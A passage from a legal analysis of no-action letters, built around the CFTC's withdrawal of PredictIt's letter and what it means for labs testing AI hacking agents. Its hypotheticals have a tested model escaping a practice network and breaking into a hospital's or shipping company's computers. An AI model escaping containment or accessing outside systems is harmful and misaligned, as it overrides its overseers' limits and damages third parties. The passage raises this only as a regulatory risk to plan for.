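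The CFTC later argued in court that PredictIt was free to carry on without the letter, since withdrawing it was not enforcement. But in the last weeks of 2022, about 2,000 traders withdrew all their money and closed their accounts, and trading fell to 24% of its long-term average, according to figures from the plaintiffs that Courthouse News reported. Those who stayed could no longer count on holding a contract until the event decided it. If they sold early, they had to accept a price that the shutdown had already distorted.

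That distortion also damaged the research. More than 140 academics had used PredictIt's data in their research or teaching, according to PredictIt's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025). Courses at West Point and the University of California at Berkeley used the market for teaching, and researchers had used its data to study how elections affect financial markets. A price is a useful forecast only if people trade on what they expect to happen. In late 2022 many were trading to get their money back, and no later payment could correct the data from those weeks.

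The academics had no good substitute for PredictIt. If it had closed, the much smaller Iowa Electronic Markets would have been the only election market with the CFTC's permission, as Legal Sports Report's *CFTC Fires Back In PredictIt Election Betting Appeal* points out. Aristotle faced the cost of an early shutdown and the loss of a platform it had spent years building.

### Why the university did not sue

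Aristotle and others went to court in September 2022. The plaintiffs eventually included two companies, seven traders and four academics. In *Why I'm Suing the Federal Government*, Hanania, one of the academics, invited other users to join the suit and told them they would have no legal expenses.

The university did not join the lawsuit, although the no-action letter named it as the sole beneficiary. In a 35-page reply to the CFTC, its lawyers contested every charge and reserved the university's rights, but they did not explain why it stayed out of the lawsuit.

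Money may explain why the university didn't join the lawsuit. It received $2,000 a month towards its costs, whereas Aristotle had a business to protect and had been waiting since late 2021 for the CFTC to license it as a full exchange. A New Zealand university may also have been reluctant to sue an American regulator. Because the university was absent, the CFTC could also argue that nobody else had the right to sue, but the appeals court rejected that argument.

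### The CFTC's charges

The trial court had not ruled after three months on the plaintiffs' request to keep the market open, so the plaintiffs appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. On January 26, 2023, with 20 days left before the deadline, that court ordered the CFTC to let trading continue during the appeal.

In March the staff replaced their one-sentence explanation with a seven-page letter. CFTC (2023) called the original relief void "as a preliminary matter" and invited the university to object. According to the letter, staff had met the university's representatives in June 2022, two months before withdrawing the relief, and told them what was wrong. The university's lawyers agree the meeting took place, so the 2022 letter surprised the university less than it surprised traders and academics, who had heard nothing.

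The CFTC's main charge, and its strongest, was that Aristotle, a for-profit company, was running the market in place of the professors. A company that supplies the platform, writes the questions, settles the trades and handles the complaints is operating a market in any ordinary sense. The university replied that the letter set no limit on what contractors could do, and that it had repeatedly told the CFTC's staff about Aristotle's role since 2017. That history makes the letter's sudden withdrawal hard to justify, but it doesn't mean that unpaid professors were running the market.

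The staff's allegations about money were weaker. They objected to the university receiving $2,000 a month. They also thought that PredictIt's fees, 10% of a trader's profits and 5% of withdrawals, would bring in far more than a small market needed, but they offered no figures of their own. The university answered that its payment only covered overheads and that PredictIt had spent more than it earned over its lifetime.

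They also listed 17 contracts that they considered off limits, including ones on who would win the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize, whether a man accused of poaching a lion in Zimbabwe would be extradited, and how many tweets Donald Trump would post in a week. The university pointed out that PredictIt had listed 6,829 markets in all. The CFTC gave the 17 only as examples, though, and its strict reading would have ruled out many more. But the chief counsel had objected only to the Ebola contract in 2014, when much of PredictIt's early list of markets already went beyond elections.

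The staff also complained about the time they had spent on a market that was supposed to run without regulation. The complaint was fair, because a no-action letter saves an agency work only if the activity stays roughly as the applicant described it, and PredictIt had generated years of questions, meetings and requests. BNN Bloomberg's *PredictIt Betting on US Elections Nixed by American Regulators* cites a similar account from four people familiar with the decision, who said staff had concluded that the university had let PredictIt stray too far from small-scale academic research.

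The plaintiffs alleged another motive in January 2025. They said that larger firms, including the exchange Kalshi and the now-bankrupt crypto company FTX, kept citing PredictIt when they asked to offer political contracts themselves, and that the CFTC's chairman had tired of explaining why PredictIt was different. The allegation, made "on information and belief", remains unproven.

### How the case ended

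The new letter did not persuade the appeals court. On May 1, 2023, the Fifth Circuit's *Unpublished Order* (2023) barred the CFTC from closing the market, or deterring people from trading on it, until 60 days after a final judgment. In July, Duncan (2023) wrote for a two-to-one majority in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that the withdrawal was probably unlawful, mainly because the agency had given no reasons for it. The majority sent the case back to the trial court with instructions to protect the market in the meantime.

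The injunctions saved the existing contracts, but PredictIt had already shrunk. It listed no new markets between the letter's withdrawal and April 2023, by which time only eleven remained, and researchers had less to study as each one expired.

The CFTC fought the case for two more years, then settled under new leadership in July 2025. *Amendment of CFTC Letter No. 14-130*, signed on July 14 by the division's acting director, Varma, let the university transfer the market to a US non-profit, the Prediction Market Research Consortium, and loosened most of the old conditions.

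| | Iowa Electronic Markets | PredictIt, 2014 letter | PredictIt, 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one person can stake on a contract | $500 | $850 | $3,500, rising with the legal limit on campaign donations |
| Traders | 2,000 per election market | 5,000 per contract | No limit |
| Who is in charge | Unpaid faculty | Three professors and an administrator, unpaid | A non-profit with a board of academics, who may receive pay |
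| Role of for-profit firms | None mentioned | Aristotle checks identities | Aristotle or others may run the market day to day |
| Political subjects | Elections | Elections, with disputed room for other subjects | Elections and other significant political questions, except war, terrorism and assassination |

The amendment allows much of what the staff had called violations two years earlier. Permitted subjects include non-criminal court decisions, international agreements that do not involve war, and declarations by international agencies. The 17 disputed contracts had included ones on the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling, the Iranian nuclear deal and the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. Contracts on whether prosecutors would charge a political figure still seem to be prohibited.

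The trial court entered final judgment on July 22. According to the company's announcement, PredictIt (2025), the judgment declares the CFTC's earlier attempts to close the market invalid and bars new ones based on the market's current structure and features. If the winning side's description is accurate, PredictIt is now far more secure than an ordinary holder of a no-action letter. That security comes from the judgment, since the amended letter left in place the staff's original power to end the relief. A change in how the market works could presumably reopen the dispute.

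In September 2025 the CFTC also licensed Aristotle to run a regulated exchange and a clearing house, which processes trades (Bloomberg Law, *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange*, 2025). The company had waited almost four years for the licences. It no longer needs a research exemption to offer political contracts, though the academic market continues under its own no-action letter.

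### What carries over to AI testing

PredictIt needed trading software, identity checks and a payment system before anyone could place a bet. A laboratory that tests hacking agents must also pay for an isolated network, secure storage and specialist staff before its first experiment, and it would recover little of that money if its exemption ended a year later.

Withdrawing an exemption would also harm people who never applied for it. The academics who used PredictIt had not applied for the no-action letter, and the CFTC's rule gave them no right to rely on it, but their data got worse as soon as the staff withdrew the letter. Outside researchers might depend in the same way on a laboratory that runs the same hacking test on each new generation of models. If the tests stopped for two years, nobody could fill the gap once the developers had retired the models released in between.

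The dispute over conditions is probably the closest parallel. PredictIt expanded beyond what its application described over several years, mostly because it became popular. An AI laboratory would do so much faster, since within a year it would probably be testing different models with different tools, perhaps on a contractor's machines. Any of these changes could void the relief. PredictIt told the staff about many of its changes and treated their silence as consent, but they still withdrew the letter in 2022. A laboratory would be wise to get each change approved in writing, but the staff may not answer, since they have no obligation to grant relief at all.

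A university laboratory might also be unable to afford a lawsuit like PredictIt's. Aristotle, PredictIt's partner, had a commercial reason to spend almost three years in court, and a laboratory may have no such partner. Even if the laboratory won, the model it had wanted to test would probably be obsolete.

The comparison does not extend to physical danger. PredictIt's traders could lose no more than $850 on a contract, and the CFTC's staff had accepted in 2014 that such small stakes were unlikely to compromise an election, so the appeals court could keep the market open at little risk to anyone. When the court weighed the harm to the public, the CFTC mainly argued that lawsuits like this one would discourage agencies from writing no-action letters at all.

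An agency that stopped a hacking test after the model broke into a hospital's network would have a much stronger argument. A judge might still require the agency to explain its decision, but would be far less likely to order that the testing continue during the lawsuit.

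## What do courts require of an agency that withdraws relief?

Under US law, an agency that withdraws relief usually has to explain why, take account of the people who relied on it and consider a less disruptive way to end it. These duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets out how federal agencies must act and when courts may review their actions. The duties apply to how the agency decides, so an agency that meets them can still withdraw the relief.

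These duties help a laboratory only if a court will hear its case. With no-action letters, there is a real risk that a court will refuse, because staff write them informally and the letters do not bind the agency's leaders. *Clarke v. CFTC*, the PredictIt ruling of July 2023, was the first appeals court decision to review the withdrawal of such a letter. The CFTC raised several objections to the court hearing the case, and a laboratory could expect to face most of them again.

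### Getting into court

The APA allows people to challenge "final agency action". The CFTC argued that withdrawing a staff letter was neither agency action nor final.

The statute's definition of agency action includes licences, and its definition of a licence ends with any "other form of permission". The CFTC pointed out that its staff had no power to license a market and that the letter gave the university no right to do anything. Duncan, writing for the majority, concluded that the letter was a form of permission, and so a licence, because the university had sought the go-ahead before putting serious money into an unregistered market and the staff had described their relief as allowing that market to operate. He also cited a 1982 case in which the Seventh Circuit reviewed the withdrawal of a special permit that excused customs brokers from ordinary requirements.

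Whether the withdrawal was final was a harder question. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The CFTC argued that a staff letter does neither, since staff only make recommendations and the commissioners can sue with or without a letter. The majority replied that the staff's decision was complete because it could not be appealed within the agency. On legal consequences, it cited the CFTC's own rule, under which the beneficiary "may rely" on a letter. The Fifth Circuit had held in 2022, in a case about Department of Labor advisory opinions, that similar wording limits an agency's freedom to act. By that reasoning, both the PredictIt letter and its withdrawal had legal consequences.

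This is probably the weakest step in the ruling. The same rule states that a no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, not the Commission. Duncan addressed that in a footnote, reading "may rely" as a sign that the Commission had given up some of its discretion too. The Supreme Court has told judges to treat finality pragmatically, which helps him, but one of its leading cases involved a much firmer assurance than a no-action letter offers. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a favourable decision would have protected a landowner for five years from suits by both agencies that could bring them.

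The CFTC next relied on *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using unapproved drugs for executions, and the FDA refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency has to choose where to use its resources and does not coerce anyone by doing nothing. The CFTC argued that if a no-action letter is a promise to do nothing, the agency alone decides whether to issue or withdraw one.

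Duncan partly agreed. An outsider who thought the staff should never have issued PredictIt's letter might well have no case, because that person would be asking a court to make the agency enforce the law. But PredictIt's supporters were challenging the withdrawal of an assurance that the rules allowed the university to rely on. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, rejects this distinction, arguing that issuing and withdrawing a no-action letter are both exercises of prosecutorial discretion, so courts should review neither.

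The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), about the DACA programme, which shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The government argued that courts could not review a decision to end a policy of non-enforcement. The Court disagreed because DACA also had a formal application process and gave recipients access to benefits such as work permits. A no-action letter has the application process but not the benefits, so *Regents* does not settle whether courts can review its withdrawal.

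The CFTC's last objection was that the plaintiffs lacked standing. To sue in federal court, plaintiffs need an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably put right. The CFTC argued that only the university could rely on the letter, and that any harm to traders and academics would come from the university's own choice to close the market. It cited a 2004 case in which college wrestling coaches lacked standing to challenge a federal policy on sex equality in sport, because the colleges might have cut their teams even without the policy.

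The majority answered that the APA lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action sue, regardless of the CFTC's rule on reliance. If the court restored the letter, PredictIt could keep operating, and the traders and academics would get back what they had lost. Outside researchers who depend on a laboratory's test results could make the same argument, provided the laboratory would resume testing. If its staff had left or the developer had cut off access to the model, the researchers would be in much the same position as the wrestling coaches.

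### How far the courts disagree

Only Duncan fully adopted this reasoning. James Ho, the second judge in the majority, admitted that the plaintiffs' theory conflicted with decisions in other circuits and that he knew of no appeals court that had accepted it. He agreed to the injunction because it was meant only to preserve the status quo until trial, and the issues were close enough to justify that. He saw no need to decide the question of finality definitively.

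James Graves dissented. He thought "permission" ordinarily meant formal authorisation, whereas the CFTC's staff had only said what they would recommend, subject to conditions and based on facts the university had supplied. The commissioners remained free to sue. He also noted that the majority had cited no case treating a no-action letter as final, and he did not want the Fifth Circuit to be the first court to do so. The parties settled in 2025, before any appeals court could decide the point definitively.

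Ho and Graves both relied on decisions from three other circuits, all about SEC letters:

- In *Board of Trade v. SEC* (Seventh Circuit, 1989), Chicago's futures exchanges objected to a letter that let a competing trading system operate without registering as an exchange. The court dismissed their petition because the letter was not a reviewable order.
- In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. SEC* (Second Circuit, 1995), a pension fund objected to a letter that let a restaurant chain leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot. The court held that such letters do not "impose or fix a legal relationship" on anyone.
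- In *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart* (Third Circuit, 2015), a church was suing the company over another shareholder proposal. The court remarked that no-action letters are informal staff views and bind nobody.

None of these cases involved a letter that had been withdrawn. Willkie, a law firm, reads the three circuits as having ruled out review of withdrawals as well as grants, which goes further than the facts of the cases. The courts' reasoning would still be a problem for a laboratory, because if a letter has no legal effect when staff issue it, it's hard to see how withdrawing it could have one. A laboratory in New York or Chicago could point out that its case is different, but it would be asking the judge not to apply language that has been settled for decades.

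### What the agency has to show

Once a case is in court, the judge asks whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, the decision must be reasonable and the agency must have reasonably explained it. The 2022 withdrawal of PredictIt's letter failed this test because the staff had accused the university of breaking the letter's terms without saying which ones.

The Supreme Court explained how well an agency must justify a change of policy in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission had tolerated a single swear word on live television, and then it stopped. The Court upheld the change. The agency had to show that it knew it was changing course, that the law allowed the new policy and that there were good reasons for it, but it did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. The Court required a more detailed justification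 where the new policy rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, or where the old policy had created serious *reliance interests*, meaning the investments and plans that people had made because of it.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Department of Labor failed that test. It had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay since 1978, then reversed itself in 2011 with almost no explanation. The official summary of the decision, reproduced on FindLaw, emphasizes how long the industry had relied on the old position, and dealers had built their pay arrangements around it. The Court refused to defer to the new rule, though the department could have lawfully adopted the same rule if it had properly explained its reasons.

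*Regents* added two duties for agencies that withdraw relief. The Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA after the attorney general concluded that it was illegal. The Court held that, even if he was right, the department should have considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the work permits and other benefits. It should also have considered how to end the programme. Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* stresses this second duty, since the department had not considered a phase-out that took account of people's plans. Vester, in *Turning Square Corners*, expects the law in this area to soften sudden reversals without unduly limiting agencies' freedom to change policy.

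The government also argued in *Regents* that nobody could reasonably rely on DACA, because the original memorandum stated that it created no rights and the protection was granted for two years at a time. The Court accepted that such disclaimers might weaken a claim of reliance, but held that the department had to weigh them itself when it made the decision to end DACA. This helps the holder of a no-action letter, which will almost certainly contain a similar disclaimer.

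An agency also has to defend its decision with the reasons it had at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). This rule explains why the CFTC's second attempt against PredictIt did badly. In March 2023, after the Fifth Circuit had heard argument, the staff issued a fuller letter. Duncan thought the letter violated the court's injunction and should not count. He examined it anyway and found that part of the case against the university rested on remarks Aristotle's lawyer had made at the hearing, months after the original decision.

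He also examined the staff's reasons for rejecting milder measures. They wrote that letting existing contracts run out would not be appropriate because past violations made future ones likely, but did not explain why. They also objected that supervising the market would take an unreasonable amount of public money, but gave no estimate. An agency that wants to end an exemption quickly could avoid both mistakes with a couple of paragraphs.

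Because the majority classed the letter as a licence, the CFTC also had to comply with section 558(c) of the APA. Law360's *5th Circ. Ruling Will Spur Challenges to No-Action Letters* notes that this requirement is in addition to the usual review. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, it must tell the holder in writing what conduct is at issue and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance. The staff had let the university argue back but hadn't given it time to fix anything. Duncan treated that failure alone as enough to make the withdrawal defective.

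Section 558(c) has exceptions that did not feature in *Clarke* but would matter a lot to a laboratory. The agency can skip the warning if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An agency could plausibly invoke the safety exception on the day a model escapes a practice network and gets into a hospital's computers. Invoking it months later over a late report or an unapproved contractor would be harder to justify.

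### The 2025 e-cigarette decision

The Supreme Court's April 2025 decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* makes parts of *Clarke* look less secure. The FDA had rejected two companies' applications to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and the companies complained that it had departed from its own guidance about what evidence an application needed. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back.

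Hall explains in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* that the Court reduced the law to two questions: whether the agency changed its position and, if so, whether it showed that it knew this and gave good reasons. On three of the companies' four complaints, the Court found no change because the FDA's earlier statements had been too tentative to count as a position.

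This could hurt the holder of a letter in which staff call their view informal and open to revision, because the agency's lawyers can argue that there was never a firm position to reverse. The argument is less convincing when the agency has let the holder work under the letter for several years.

The Supreme Court's remark about reliance is a greater threat to *Clarke*. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the Court does not treat a mere belief about future enforcement as a serious reliance interest, and the holder of a no-action letter has roughly that kind of belief. But the e-cigarette companies based theirs on a general statement of the FDA's priorities, while PredictIt had a letter about its own market, issued under a rule that expressly allowed reliance. That difference seems enough to save this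 part of *Clarke*, at least where the agency has a rule like the CFTC's. Without such a rule, a laboratory's reliance argument would be much weaker than it was before 2025.

The Court also left open whether the duty to explain a change of position applies to non-binding guidance. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) cites a footnote in which Justice Alito assumed that it did because neither side had disputed it, and noted that the Court's earlier cases had involved more formal policies. The question therefore remains open for no-action letters, which are among the least formal written policies.

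The main ground of *Clarke* still holds. An agency that gives no reasons has acted arbitrarily whether or not anyone relied on its earlier view, and section 558(c) doesn't depend on reliance either. *Wages* does weaken the criticism of the longer letter from March 2023, because Duncan used PredictIt's reliance to justify demanding a fuller explanation.

On the fourth complaint, the FDA admitted that it had changed course by ignoring the companies' marketing plans, but argued that reading them would have made no difference. The Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider that argument. A court may overlook a mistake that plainly did not affect the outcome, but an agency cannot always save its decision by showing that it would have reached the same result. An agency may therefore be able to defend a sloppy withdrawal when the violation behind it was obvious.

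Under *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, an agency can also avoid explaining why it changed its reading of a statute if the court finds that the statute clearly supports the new reading. If an authority withdrew a laboratory's letter on the ground that the tests had always been illegal, and the judge agreed, the laboratory could contest little except the timing. A post on Notice & Comment argues that the agency must still consider a phase-out. Its author works for Governing for Impact, an advocacy group that has written in support of the duty to explain changes, but the argument fits *Regents*, where the Supreme Court assumed that DACA was illegal and still found fault with the way the department had ended it.

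### A one-line withdrawal

Suppose Congress has put an agency in charge of AI testing, and the agency has copied the CFTC's rule on letters. A laboratory has a letter covering its tests of hacking agents. After two years, the agency writes to the laboratory: "The laboratory has not complied with the terms of its letter, which is withdrawn. All testing must end within 30 days."

Where a laboratory can sue matters most at this stage. In the Fifth Circuit's states, Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, a trial judge would probably follow *Clarke* and hear the case. A laboratory based elsewhere can usually sue in its home state, where the events happened, or where the agency has its headquarters, which is often Washington. PredictIt's supporters sued in Texas, but a magistrate judge there recommended moving the case to Washington.

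If a judge does hear the case, the one-line message meets almost none of the courts' requirements. The table lists what is missing and what a better-advised agency might have written.

| Duty | What the message lacks | What would probably satisfy a court |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | Any named condition or evidence | The date on which a model left the practice network, and the condition this broke |
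| Weigh reliance | Any mention of staff, equipment or unfinished studies | An account of what the laboratory would lose, and why the danger outweighs it |
| Consider milder measures | Any reason for stopping every test | Why a halt to networked tests alone, or stronger containment, would not be enough |
| Allow a chance to comply, if the letter is a licence | A written warning before the decision | A notice with a deadline for repairs, or a finding that safety could not wait |
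| Avoid after-the-fact reasons | A record of what the staff thought at the time | A fresh decision, if the agency wants to rely on new facts |

A competent lawyer could write the better version in a few days. It would be hard to challenge, because judges give agencies considerable latitude once they have explained their decisions, and even more on technical safety questions.

The example also favours the laboratory by assuming an agency that does not exist. Protection from prosecution for hacking would have to come from the Department of Justice, whose charging policy disclaims any enforceable right. Withdrawing such an assurance is very close to deciding whom to prosecute, the kind of decision to which *Heckler* applies most strongly. The laboratory might have defences if it were later charged, but it probably could not sue to get the assurance back.

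### What the winner gets

A court that finds a withdrawal unlawful normally sets it aside and returns the matter to the agency, which can then withdraw the relief again with better reasons. In *Regents* the Supreme Court expressly left the department free to reconsider DACA. The CFTC tried again to withdraw PredictIt's relief before the appeals court had ruled on its first attempt. The injunction was still protecting PredictIt when the CFTC's leadership changed. A laboratory with a similar injunction might lose its relief before any such change.

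An extra year might still let a laboratory finish a study or hand its methods to someone else. To get that time, the laboratory would need a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are while the case goes on. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favoured the order.

The requirement of irreparable harm should be the easiest to meet. A plaintiff cannot recover damages from the government under the APA, so the laboratory could not recover what it spends or loses because of an unlawful withdrawal. The Fifth Circuit also counted the damage to PredictIt's research data as irreparable harm, and a gap in a series of tests should qualify.

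Courts are slow, though. When the trial judge had not ruled after three months, PredictIt's supporters could appeal only because an older Supreme Court case lets courts treat a long silence as a refusal in some circumstances. PredictIt had almost six months between the CFTC's letter and its deadline. A laboratory given 30 days would probably have shut down its equipment before any judge had considered its case.

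### When the relief comes with money

Researchers who had lost federal grants ran into another limit in 2025. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, had adopted internal guidance against funding research on several subjects, including diversity and gender identity, and cancelled many existing grants. A federal trial court in Massachusetts ruled that the guidance and the cancellations were unlawful. That August, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) left the ruling on the guidance in force while the government appealed, but suspended the part of the decision that restored the grants.

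Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote, since four of her colleagues would have left the whole ruling in force and the other four would have suspended all of it. In her view, a challenge to a general policy belongs in an ordinary federal court, while a claim to money under a particular grant belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for contract and other money claims against the government. She acknowledged that researchers might have to bring two cases, perhaps one after the other, because the claims court cannot take a case while another court is considering substantially the same facts. Striking down the guidance would not by itself restore a grant that the NIH had cancelled under it. E&E News' *Imminent Supreme Court ruling could doom lawsuits over canceled grants* notes that the claims court can award money but cannot reverse a termination.

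The researchers had argued that they could not continue their projects without federal money. The Court's majority inferred that they also could not repay it if the government eventually won, so the government was the side facing irreparable harm. A small laboratory that seeks emergency relief because it is nearly out of money should expect to face the same argument.

Lower courts have since followed Barrett's division. JD Supra reports that the First Circuit, the appeals court for Massachusetts, adopted it in 2026 when it ruled on the NIH's policies. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the same court held that a broad pause in federal funding had been arbitrary and capricious, but that the trial court had no power to order the government to pay the states the money it had withheld. The states therefore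 had to seek that money elsewhere.

The limit is not absolute. AAUP's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), which an association of university professors filed in a case about Harvard's funding, argued that the Supreme Court's order covered only claims under the Administrative Procedure Act and left courts free to act under other statutes or the Constitution. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported that on November 16, 2026, the Court declined to hear the government's appeal against orders restoring about $1 billion in grants to University of California researchers. The researchers keep their grants, but the refusal sets no precedent, and the 2025 order remains the Court's own reasoning on the subject.

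A plain no-action letter should avoid the problem, since restoring it would not require the government to pay anyone. A laboratory that tests models under a federal grant or contract is at greater risk, because it could win back its permission and still lack the money to use it. If its exemption is a term of the funding agreement, the government might argue that the whole dispute is about a contract and belongs in a court that can't restore the exemption.

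### Legitimate expectation in England

English courts can sometimes go further and hold a public body to its promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The best-known case is *Coughlan* (Court of Appeal, 1999). A health authority had moved Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients into a purpose-built home and promised that they could live there for as long as they chose. It later decided to close the home to save money. The court held that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. An American court reviewing the same decision under the APA would have concentrated on whether the authority had weighed the patients' reliance and explained its decision.

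The doctrine can also cover informal assurances. In *MFK Underwriting* (1989), investors claimed that the tax authority had gone back on what it had told them about how it would tax certain bonds. The court accepted that such an assurance could bind the authority if the taxpayer had disclosed everything relevant and received a clear, unqualified answer. The investors lost because the answers they received weren't clear enough.

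A British laboratory would face the same difficulty if its letter reserved the right to withdraw it, because that reservation is a qualification. The laboratory might get notice and a fair hearing, but it would be unlikely to get permanent permission. *Coughlan* also involved only a few people, and keeping the promise would have cost the authority only money. A court would be much less willing to hold a regulator to a promise that put strangers' computers at risk.

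### Would agencies stop writing letters?

The most serious objection to judicial review is that it could lead agencies to grant researchers less relief in the first place. The CFTC told the Fifth Circuit that if every informal letter could lead to a lawsuit, agencies would stop writing such letters and the public would be worse off. This argument had support, because the same court had warned in an earlier decision against discouraging informal advice.

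In his analysis for Brookings, Connor Raso predicted that some agencies would respond by closing their programmes. Others would delete wording like "may rely" and make applicants accept in writing that they relied on a letter at their own risk. The rest would write shorter letters that gave the facts and an answer without explanation, as the SEC sometimes did already. Willkie likewise expected relief to become rarer and slower. Short letters would be a particular problem for a laboratory, which needs to know which safeguards persuaded the staff so that it doesn't change them by accident.

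Raso also called the ruling a "one-way ratchet", which seems overstated. Staff could grant relief with a signature, but in his reading only the whole agency could withdraw it, after public comment or a formal hearing. If so, an administration that disliked regulation could issue letters that its successors would struggle to cancel. But the Fifth Circuit required reasons and a chance to comply, and the CFTC's staff could have supplied both without a commissioners' vote. For example, they could have given the university 90 days to take over running the market from Aristotle, and withdrawn the letter if it did not.

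He was right that the law treats the two decisions differently. A hospital that feared a laboratory's hacking tests probably could not challenge the letter that allowed them, because it would be asking a court to make the agency enforce the law. The laboratory could sue to keep the letter, at least in the Fifth Circuit. That gives an agency a reason to refuse a risky application at the start. After approving one, it has a reason to delay a withdrawal that it might have to defend in court, and the people near the test bear the risk in the meantime.

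Duncan took the CFTC's warning seriously but thought it also counted against the agency. An agency's decisions are legitimate partly because it gives adequate reasons for them, especially when people have organised their affairs around an earlier decision. He could have added that a letter staff may cancel without explanation isn't worth much to its holder, so the public would lose less than the CFTC supposed if there were fewer such letters.

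There is little evidence yet of the retreat that Raso predicted. The CFTC's rule still contains the words "may rely", and in 2025 its staff gave PredictIt more generous terms than before. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abolished its programme, but it did so before the Fifth Circuit ruled. However, the CFTC is only one agency, under sympathetic leadership, and its record cannot show how many applicants elsewhere heard informally that a letter was no longer worth requesting.

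## Whom does a promise not to enforce bind?

A laboratory could still face a lawsuit or prosecution while its no-action letter is in effect, because the letter binds very few of the people who might bring a case. Under the CFTC's rule, 17 C.F.R. § 140.99(a)(2), a letter binds only the division that issued it, not the commissioners, who decide whether to sue.

The rule narrows the promise in other ways. Under the eCFR text, a letter concerns a specific provision of the CFTC's own statute or rules, and it takes effect only if staff put it in writing, sign it and send it in final form. An applicant can ask for the letter to cover other people but must name them, so a laboratory would want to list its contractors and the company that hosts its computers. According to a CFTC advisory, a no-action letter covers only the specific facts it addresses.

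That could leave a hacking test uncovered just when something goes wrong. The letter would probably describe an evaluation on the laboratory's own practice network. If the model gets out of that network and breaks into another system, the break-in is not the activity that staff approved, and they would not normally write a new letter about something that has already happened.

### One test, seven possible opponents

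Suppose again that Congress has put an agency in charge of AI testing, and that the agency has copied the CFTC's rule. One of its divisions gives a laboratory a letter that covers a hacking evaluation and accidental contact with outside computers. The model escapes and copies files from a shipping company's server.

| Who might act | What they could do | Does the letter stop them? | What the laboratory could argue |
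|---|---|---|---|
| The division that wrote the letter | Recommend enforcement | Yes, while the letter stands and the facts match it | It kept to the terms |
| The agency's leaders or another division | Bring a case under the agency's own rules | No | The agency had told it the test was lawful, if the letter goes that far |
| Another federal agency | Enforce its own statute, such as export controls | No | It did not break that statute |
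| Federal prosecutors | Bring charges under the CFAA | No | Nobody intended the access; possibly, it relied on an official reading of the law |
| A state attorney general or local prosecutor | Bring charges under the state's hacking law | No | Nobody intended the access, if the state's law requires intent |
| The shipping company | Sue under the CFAA or for negligence | No | Nobody intended the access; it took reasonable care |
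| Foreign authorities | Bring charges under their own law, for example if the server is in their country | No | Whatever defences that law allows |

Other agencies' letters have the same gap. FinTech Futures' *No-Action Letters from the CFPB* warned applicants that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau letter would apply only to the Bureau and was no "get-out-of-jail-free card".

A promise from a federal prosecutor would offer more protection, but it might not bind the whole Department of Justice. In *United States v. Annabi* (1985), the federal appeals court in New York held that a plea agreement ordinarily binds only the US attorney's office that made it. A laboratory in California whose model broke into a server in New York would want a promise from the department's headquarters that clearly covered every office. The department's charging policy applies nationwide but gives nobody an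 enforceable right.

Private plaintiffs are the hardest to deal with, because no federal official can promise that private plaintiffs will not sue. *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (Price, 2017), a law review article on when people may rely on official promises not to enforce a law, gives the example of marijuana businesses. During the Obama administration, the Justice Department said it would mostly leave these businesses alone if they followed their states' laws. Private parties could still sue them under federal racketeering law, and at least one such suit ended in a settlement.

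Decades of official inaction may not protect a company either. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), drug company sales representatives sued for overtime pay, although the Department of Labor had never challenged the industry's practice. The companies won because the Supreme Court agreed with their reading of the law. Price points out that if the Court had disagreed, they could have been liable for a practice the department had long tolerated.

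### If an official said it was legal

A person who breaks the law because an official misstated it has a defence in some criminal cases. This defence comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair warning of what the law punishes. The Supreme Court developed it in three cases.

An Ohio commission investigating communism let witnesses refuse to answer questions on the ground that their answers might incriminate them. But a state immunity statute had removed that privilege, and the state convicted the witnesses for staying silent. In *Raley v. State of Ohio* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State" and reversed all the convictions except one, on which it divided evenly.

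*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) concerned a ban on protests "near" a courthouse. Senior police officers had let demonstrators gather across the street, and the state then prosecuted the demonstrators for being there. The Court reversed the convictions because the word "near" left the police some room to interpret the ban on the spot. It added that the police could not have given permission for murder or robbery.

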